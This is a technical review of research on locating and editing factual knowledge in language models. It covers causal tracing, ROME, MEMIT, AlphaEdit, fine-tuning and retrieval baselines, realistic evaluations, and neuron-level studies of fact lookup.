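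They measured the tracing effect at a layer as the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so 1 means that restoring the layer brought the right answer all the way back. They restored five neighbouring layers at a time and used the token with the strongest effect. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability an edit achieved. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from $p$ to $p'$, the score is

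$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that takes "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5.

Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, with clusters in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The exact positions are somewhat uncertain, because the peaks moved when the researchers changed how many layers they restored at once. But the peaks varied enough to test whether a fact's location predicts the best place to edit it.

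If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect at layer 6. The correlation there was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent (an R² of 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, 0.1 of a percentage point more than the choice of layer alone.

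The result held in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE benchmark, and when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It could still have arisen because most facts are so spread out that every layer holds a piece of them, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers and found that tracing added only 0.2 points.

### Five versions of the editing problem

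The two experiments may have tested different things. Causal tracing measures what restores a true answer when noise hides the subject, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the editing problem until it nearly matched causal tracing. Their example was the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain".

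They tried each version with four methods: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from adding tracing, for any of the four methods.

| Version | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make a false answer, "Sweden", likely | 0.2 |
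| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make likely whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" likely | 3.2 |

The erasure result is probably the most surprising, because removing a fact would seem to require finding it first, while an edit elsewhere in the model might be enough to override the old answer with a new one.

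Fact forcing is the closest to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and the same target. But tracing helped noticeably only with fine-tuning, adding 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME and MEMIT it added less than one point. The other versions differ in their target and in whether the edit raises or lowers a probability. Neither difference mattered much, so the researchers attribute the gain to the noise. This makes sense because, with noisy input, editing and tracing do nearly the same job, restoring a missing answer to a damaged run. That job has no practical use, since nobody needs a model to name the country of a university that the prompt has hidden.

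### How much was there to explain?

The headline figure of 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because no measurement of the facts can predict which edits will succeed when nearly all of them do. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last.

Almost all the variance must then come from layer 28. The paper's regression errors imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Eight layers scoring 0.98 and one scoring zero would produce 0.31 even if scores didn't vary between facts, so edits at layer 28 must have failed almost completely. They would be expected to fail because ROME writes the new value at the last token of the subject, and no attention follows the final MLP layer to carry that value to the end of the prompt. Most of what "choice of layer" explains is therefore the difference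 between layer 28 and the other eight layers.

The paper also contains better tests, in which the choice of layer leaves more variance for tracing to explain. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing added 0.2 points. With MEMIT, the layer explained 67.7 per cent, and tracing added 0.1 points. For ROME's paraphrase scores, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance, tracing alone explained 0.1 per cent, and both together explained 30.3 per cent. Some of the remaining 70 per cent is surely noise, because the paraphrased prompts begin with unrelated text. Still, if tracing were a good guide to where a fact can be changed, it should have explained more. When the researchers averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative at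 most layers.

The negative result still holds: a fact's location does not predict the best place to edit it. The best evidence for this is in the paper's appendix, not in the figure people usually cite. The result covers short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards.

The appendix also shows that the best layer to edit depends on the goal of the edit. The group had the unedited model write five short texts about each subject, then measured how much less likely those texts became after the edit. This is a rough test of whether the edit changes other things the model says about the subject, such as whether changing an island's country also makes the model describe it as a university campus. Editing later layers did better on this test, while editing earlier ones generally did better on the other scores.

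### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Training left the university's country in particular layers, but an editor can write a different country into some other layer and the rest of the model will use it. They note that swapping a transformer's layers around does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream, and they leave this puzzle open.

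They argue that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but not where an editor should change the weights. Other researchers have since replied that output tracing picks out the wrong components and that the fact-lookup layers are the right ones to edit.

Hase's group say tracing usefully drew attention to the last token of the subject and to the early and middle MLP layers. Editing experiments were also needed to identify the MLP layers, since attention layers can have large tracing effects too. ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, but only on average, and the group note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

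### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers also often make the reverse inference. They locate a behaviour, edit the model there, and treat success as confirmation that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They studied truthfulness in general rather than single facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

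Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs while the model generates text. As a control, they applied the method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing the random ones often had no visible effect. Most people would have taken this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

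But the method takes both the location and the direction from the same activations. A head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction, so it may fail because of the edit and not because of where it is. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. At layer $l$ their edit adds

$$\langle a^l, o^l \rangle\, W^l b^l$$

to the residual stream, where $o^l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $W^l$ is the matrix that writes them into the stream. Training chooses $a^l$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b^l$, which sets its direction. The training objective makes truthful answers more likely relative to false ones, and forcing $b^l$ to be zero for all but the chosen heads keeps the edit local.

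With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all 1,024, but the same random sets that had failed before often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads picked at random and found five that matched the full training, none of which had an accurate probe. If several unrelated places work equally well, success at one can't show that the behaviour is located there.

Location still mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The heads with accurate probes also still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares the probabilities of fixed answers. Even so, the experiment helps explain the GPT-J result. ROME also searches at the chosen layer for any vector that makes the model produce the new answer, and a good enough search can succeed at many layers, whether or not the old answer came from there.

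### The same fact in different words

Both experiments take for granted that there is a location to find. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, questioned that for individual neurons. If a fact belongs to a few knowledge neurons, the same ones should turn up however the question is worded. The researchers located neurons separately for each of several phrasings of a fact and computed a consistency score:

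$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

This measure is lenient, because a neuron counts as consistent if it appears for two phrasings out of many. Even so, three methods of finding the neurons agreed in classing 77 per cent of facts in Llama-3 8B as inconsistent, with average scores of about 0.03. The share was 55 per cent in Llama-2 7B and 42 per cent in GPT-2. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and even the "consistent" facts in Llama-3 averaged below 0.2, so the two groups differ in degree.

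The researchers then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing to zero. In Llama-3 8B, the score for how well the erasure carried over to other phrasings was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

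Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are associated more with the question than with the fact, and that attention selects among them. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons for that question became less active, while the activity of other neurons hardly changed.

Their conclusion doesn't rule out a stable store at the subject's name. One of their examples compares "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of" with "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of". In a model that reads left to right, everything computed at "Ahlhaus" is identical for both prompts. The prompts can differ only in what the model computes at later tokens and in how much each neuron at the name contributes to the answer. The neuron-finding methods score neurons by their effect on that answer, so many of the neurons they find may be ones that handle the wording.

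Chen and colleagues also used the inconsistency to choose neurons, ranking them by their average score across phrasings minus a penalty for variation. For inconsistent facts in Llama-3 8B, erasure then scored 0.30 on other phrasings, though only 0.34 on the original wording, and perplexity rose by just 9 per cent. This improved on the other two ways of choosing neurons, but they did not compare it with a method that ignores neurons.

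### Choosing a layer in 2026

If a fact's trace doesn't predict the best layer for editing it, that layer might hardly depend on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Using a more stable version of ROME, they edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across all the facts.

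Editing every fact at the same layer nearly always worked almost as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 100 per cent, and the best fixed layer gave 98.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was on WikiBio, a set of biographical statements, where Gemma's accuracy fell from 93.0 to 85.4 per cent. These gaps probably overstate the possible gain from locating each fact, because when dozens of layers are tried, the best result is partly due to chance.

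However, several other layers often did almost as well as the "golden layer", and which layer was best varied with the dataset and the score. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer was usually best for leaving other facts alone, presumably because an edit there changes hardly anything.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also devised a shortcut. For each layer $L$, with weights $\theta_L$, they compute

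$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(Q_i, K_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

where $Q_i$ is a question, $K_i$ the old answer, $K_i'$ the new one and $\ell$ the model's prediction error. Each gradient describes how changing the layer's weights would change the error. The sum is large when the layer strongly affects both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. The paper shows that a higher score lowers an upper limit on the weight change needed to install the new answer. This is an argument about how easily a layer can take an edit, averaged over a sample of facts, so it doesn't require any of those facts to be stored there.

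The method ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, and it usually chose a slightly better layer than causal tracing did. The paper also includes a comparison missing from the GPT-J study, between the traced layer and layers picked at random. These are overall scores on zsRE, with the random column averaged over three layers:

| Model | Random layer | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
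|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Tracing beat chance in all three models. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because averaging traces over many facts can identify a decent layer for the whole set even when a single fact's trace doesn't help to place that fact's edit. But the evidence is weak, because the comparison used only three random layers and one dataset, and in Gemma the random layers did better than the traced one on paraphrases.

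*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea of editing at a fixed layer. Its editor, MOSE, multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding a correction to it, so that thousands of successive edits don't inflate the weights. It also chooses a layer afresh for new knowledge, favouring layers whose neurons respond strongly to the input and whose output needs relatively little change. In tests on Llama-3 8B with CounterFact, editing a preset layer gave the weakest results, editing the selected layer did better, and editing the selected layer and its two neighbours did best.

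Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge is spread over different layers. But the preset layer was just the one they used for ROME, and Yoon's group had already found, when they searched Llama-3 8B, that the choice of layer makes a considerable difference. The best fixed layer would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether MOSE gained by matching layers to facts or by avoiding a mediocre default. The last comparison also changes both which layers are edited and how many.

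All of these models write from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can draw on the whole text. That removes the restriction that made the last subject token special, since "Needle" can now draw on the rest of the question. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with ordinary models of similar size, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Causal tracing pointed to the same site in all four, the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. The result is not very surprising for Dream, which began as a copy of Qwen's weights, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

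Park and Jo then applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at successively higher layers of the diffusion models. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in roughly the early-to-middle layers, a range that partly overlapped the one found by tracing. Tracing agreed with the best place to edit more closely in some models than in others, so they chose the layers for their main experiments by measuring edit success directly.

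A suitable location also didn't guarantee a successful edit. Edits to LLaDA succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the new answer was one token long. With four-token answers, the success rate was 27 per cent in LLaDA and 89 per cent in Llama-3. MEMIT had prepared the edit for a blank answer, and the edit often stopped working once LLaDA had filled in part of the answer. Preparing the edit for partly filled answers as well, at the same layers, raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers to 73 per cent.

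## Tests of whether an edited model uses the corrected fact

Most of the scores so far measure whether an edited model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one, on the original prompt or a rewording of it. Someone who wants an error corrected needs more than that. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The new statement is false, but a true correction would have to pass the same tests: the model should draw the right conclusions from the new fact, handle a sentence that denies it, state it in an ordinary answer, and still give it after thousands of other edits.

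### Facts that follow from the edit

An edit that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English should also change its language family from Romance to Germanic. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark to test for them. Editing methods mostly failed to update related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The same year Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. After an edit that installs a new British prime minister, for instance, the model has to name the prime minister's spouse. Edited models recalled the new facts well but did very badly on the chained questions.

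This may be because ROME and MEMIT attach the new fact to the pattern of activations that "Darrieux" produces in a few chosen layers. A question about the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…* doesn't contain her name. The model first has to identify the star, and it may do so only after the edited layers. If later layers also hold the old fact, the model will probably answer "French".

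### Asking what her mother tongue is not

If a model has learned from an edit that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, it should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine ROME-style editing methods, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also reversed the edits, so that some models received "is not English" as the new fact. For MEMIT in Llama-3 8B, the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the edit's target word. The second and fourth columns of figures should be close to zero.

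| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On the first three datasets, including the word "not" in the edit or the question made surprisingly little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing methods create a shortcut from the name to the output word that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny change to the pixels makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both techniques search for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring that the change make sense.

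The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than it looks. The researchers give no results for unedited models, so we can't tell how often Llama-3 would have completed "is not" with "French" before the edit. If it often did, the edited model may just be treating English as it used to treat French. The reversed edits are also less surprising given how the editor works. The vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, and in both cases the editor searches for a value at that token that makes "English" likely, so it has no obvious way to store a denial. The researchers' claim that every method collapses on every dataset is also too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, after an ordinary edit with any of the nine methods, the model gave the target word for only 4 to 8 per cent of the "is not" questions.

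The results of their true-or-false test are harder to dismiss, because it involves no negation. They asked edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", leaving out any that a model accepted both before and after the edit. The models often rejected the new answer in these statements, even though they would readily produce it themselves. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 accepted 64.6 per cent of the new CounterFact statements and 32.8 per cent of those from MQuAKE, while Qwen2.5 7B accepted 37.3 and 14.9 per cent.

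### Answers in the model's own words

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested real corrections instead of CounterFact's false statements. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. Then they asked the questions again and let the model answer freely. Across six editing methods, Llama-2 7B answered an average of 38.5 per cent correctly, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests.

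That average includes very low scores for GRACE (1.2 per cent) and WISE (21.6 per cent), which store edits in added memory modules. The located edits, ROME and MEMIT, repaired 58.5 and 55.2 per cent of the errors, and a fine-tuning baseline called FT-M repaired 61.1 per cent.

To find out why the usual scores were so high, Yang and colleagues changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3 8B. The usual test relies on teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

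| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

For ROME, the biggest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added something wrong or repeated themselves. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics but kept repeating the name. The edit seems to have taught the model the answer but not where the answer ends. That may be fairly easy to fix, but a user who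 reads a right answer followed by a wrong one still doesn't know which to believe.

### Why repeated edits damage a model

In those experiments every edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another to the same copy. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested answered more than 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly, and they had lost nearly all their unrelated knowledge. Models edited with FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent, but FT-M also seriously damaged their knowledge of other facts.

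Much of this is the spillover from single ROME edits accumulating. Over $n$ edits, the output for any other key $k$ shifts by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and new value of edit $i$, $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before that edit, and $p_i$ is the overlap between $k_i$ and $k$. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output by 1 per cent of its length. If the directions are random, 2,000 edits move it by about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ per cent. If they all agree, the edits move it by 20 times its length.

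Each update tries to preserve the matrix's current behavior, including any damage from earlier edits, and nothing in the method restores the original outputs. The altered outputs also feed into later layers and change the keys there, so the model may no longer retrieve a fact stored under an old key. Yang and colleagues observed the result with only 100 edits to Llama-3, which they made with MEMIT in five batches. The success rate for the first batch fell as they added more batches, and the new batches were also less and less successful.

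### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting the directions in which an update can change the matrix. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the knowledge to preserve, which they estimated from 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They decompose the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ into its eigenvectors and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero. For such a vector $u$,

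$$\|K_0^\top u\|^2 = u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = 0$$

so none of the old keys has any component along $u$. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these vectors, then $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ projects onto the directions that the old keys do not use, and $PK_0 = 0$. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ therefore leaves the old outputs exactly as they were, however large $\Delta$ is:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

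The editor can then concentrate on the new facts. With $K_1$ and $V_1$ for their keys and target values and $K_p$ for the keys of all earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The first term installs the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, as in MEMIT, the solution is

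$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

In practice the guarantee is approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count any up to 0.01 as zero. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 on rewriting, 94.2 on paraphrases and 67.9 on neighbours, compared with 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. The unedited model scored 89.5 on neighbours, so AlphaEdit still changed many facts that should have stayed the same. On a set of general language tests, Llama-3 kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the older methods brought its scores close to zero by 2,000.

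Some of AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT may have little to do with the projection. In their negation tests, Liu and colleagues gave every method AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, and MEMIT then scored 99.6 on rewriting after 2,000 edits to Llama-3, compared with 99.4 for AlphaEdit. They did not measure damage to unrelated facts, where the projection should help most. AlphaEdit also did no better than MEMIT on negation, answering 73.1 per cent of the "is not" questions from CounterFact with the target word.

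Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, but the edited models generated incoherent text. The researchers found a fault in the text-generation code, but the text was still poor after they worked around it. They could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or the edits.

Suresh and Hariharan also tried newer models. AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B but failed in Gemma-2 2B, where accuracy on edited zsRE facts was 0.43 per cent. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, and they suspect that this breaks the assumption that a change to the matrix reaches the residual stream unaltered. The method also failed in Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence because, in their set-up, Phi-3 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even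 before editing.

At 5,000 edits, rewrite scores fell to between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models tested at that length, about what a coin toss would give. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8 per cent and Llama-3 8B to 69.4, while the other two had not recovered. More edits seem unlikely to repair a model, so the evaluation may be faulty. The general tests give clearer evidence of lasting damage. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, Llama-3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

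### Fine-tuning as the comparison

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, by many of the researchers behind the realistic tests, probably has the best comparison between located edits and fine-tuning. They made 3,000 edits with each method and had the models generate free-form answers. The percentages below are for edited zsRE questions. RLEdit trains a second network to propose the weight changes.

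| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

Fine-tuning also left Llama-3's general abilities almost unchanged, with an average score of 57.0 compared with 57.3 before the edits. It took about 0.3 seconds per edit, compared with 12 seconds for AlphaEdit. In a larger test, the researchers installed 100,000 facts in a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. The model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time when the prompt used the original wording and 57.6 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded.

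Fine-tuning was weakest on reworded prompts. On CounterFact in Llama-3, it scored 33.2 on them, against 39.9 for AlphaEdit and 48.5 for MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit put random text before the prompt during the edit, which helps the edited model handle the irrelevant text in CounterFact's rewordings. When the researchers gave fine-tuning the same kind of examples, it scored higher than both.

The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because fine-tuning trained the model on all 3,000 facts repeatedly, while AlphaEdit had to apply them as they arrived. The researchers reply that someone who maintains a model can keep a list of past corrections and retrain on the whole list whenever new ones arrive. This is reasonable, since the training takes little compute.

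The winning method trained one small part of the model, since training the whole model had worked poorly and damaged general abilities. The researchers chose the part by trying 160 options in Llama-3 and similar sets in the other two models. Training nearly any of these parts gave close to perfect success on the edited questions. The parts differed mainly in how well the new facts carried over to reworded questions and how much general ability the model kept. The best part was in layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3 and in layer 6 of 28 in Qwen. The search was therefore useful, but it didn't depend on knowing where the model had stored the old facts.

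### Leaving the weights alone

The other alternative is to put the corrected fact in the prompt. A retrieval system stores the corrections, searches for those that seem relevant to a question, and adds them to the prompt. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared this with weight editing on a realistic scale. It used 506,035 questions and answers built from changes to the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. The models studied could not yet answer about 82 per cent of the questions. Even by editing researchers' own standards, retrieval and ordinary continued fine-tuning could do better than specialised editors. However, retrieval makes every query slower and can do poorly on questions that chain several facts.

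Editing papers often leave this comparison out. Yang and colleagues did not test corrections in the prompt. Liu and colleagues excluded retrieval because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so they do not count it as true editing, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) excludes it for the same reason. According to *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), retrieval is meant to supplement what a model knows, whereas editing is meant to overwrite particular facts and preserve the rest. That distinction matters to someone who has to remove information from a model before releasing its weights, but much less to someone who just wants the right answer about Danielle Darrieux.

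Some recent methods that their developers call editing rely on retrieval. The system in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) searches a store of edited facts for the one closest to the question and gives it to the model to reason with. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small add-on module for each edit. The module switches on when the model's internal representation of an input is close enough to a stored one. Deleting the stored representation undoes the edit, which is an advantage when a correction turns out to be mistaken. But GRACE also matches inputs to stored representations, and its accuracy fell to zero under ordinary question-answering conditions, so such triggers need testing on realistic prompts.

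There seems to be no publicly documented case of a company correcting facts in a deployed model by locating and editing the weights that store them. Companies don't disclose everything they do to their models, so this is only weak evidence that none of them does it. Commercial assistants commonly use web search to find facts newer than their training data.

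## Athletes and their sports: editing the layers that look facts up

In December 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about how a language model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. They failed to explain the process neuron by neuron, as they had hoped, but they did establish which layers carry out each part of it. In 2024 another group used the same division to decide which layers to edit in newer models.

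### From a name to a sport

The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine the two names before it can look up the sport.

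To find out where this happens, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another along a chosen route. In causal tracing, by contrast, a changed activation can affect every later component. In one experiment, they ran the model on a prompt about a basketball player but replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP layer with its output from a run on a baseball player. They made this replacement only on the direct route to the model's final prediction. If the prediction moved towards baseball, that component had been contributing the sport directly to the answer.

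Few components had much direct effect. The most interesting were attention heads that attend from "of" to the athlete's name, especially one in layer 16. The researchers turned that head's weights into a three-way classifier and used it to replace everything the model does from layer 16 onwards. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent, so the sport must already be present at the name by layer 16.

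The classifier could also read the sport much earlier, and by layer 6 it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Removing the text before the name made little difference, and neither did replacing the output of attention from layer 2 onwards with its average. With all these simplifications made at once, the model still got the sport right for 85 per cent of the athletes. So in Pythia, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later attention heads extract it for the answer. This fits the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* but is more exact about the lookup.

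### Looking for an explanation in the neurons

The five lookup layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the Google DeepMind team wanted to know what they do with a name. What reaches them is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. For a neuron with key $k$,

$$k\cdot(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}) + k\cdot(\text{Tim}+\text{Duncan}) = k\cdot(\text{Michael}+\text{Duncan}) + k\cdot(\text{Tim}+\text{Jordan})$$

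so a neuron that matches both of these basketball players must also match Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, who may not play basketball at all. The layers need some non-linear step to tell the real names from the mixtures.

Two experiments count against the simplest explanation, which is that single neurons look the facts up. A neuron that computes $\max(0, \text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$ fires only when both names are present, and it could then output everything the model knows about Jordan. If neurons worked like this, the five layers would operate in parallel and wouldn't need the connections between them, but cutting those connections did real damage. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Jordan. When the researchers switched neurons off one at a time and measured the effect on nine such facts, the effects were almost unrelated from one fact to another, except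 for two facts whose answers are both years.

They also measured how much each neuron responds to the combination of names beyond what the separate names explain:

$$E(\text{both}) - E(\text{first only}) - E(\text{last only}) + E(\text{neither})$$

This excess is zero for a neuron that just adds up the names and positive for one that detects the pair. Among neurons that feed the extracting head, typically only about 23 per cent of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier neurons must have begun combining the names.

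A second explanation was that the early layers scramble each name into its own arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. Pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport until the lookup began, but a probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a noticeable step between layers 4 and 5. A looser version of the idea could still be true, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

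They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

The Google DeepMind team explains the failure by arguing that looking up a sport is mostly memorisation. Knowing LeBron James's team barely helps to predict Donovan Mitchell's. A network that recognises objects can build on edges and shapes, but one that memorises has no general rules to use, so its intermediate steps needn't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. You could describe each neuron by listing its response to every athlete, but that only replaces one lookup table with many. There may be nothing more to understand, although the argument doesn't prove this, since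 a network could still happen to memorise facts in a way people can follow.

Nanda's group concluded that researchers don't need a neuron-level explanation here. They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors, and studying what those vectors represent and how later layers use them. They also took the result as evidence against the goal of explaining every part of a model.

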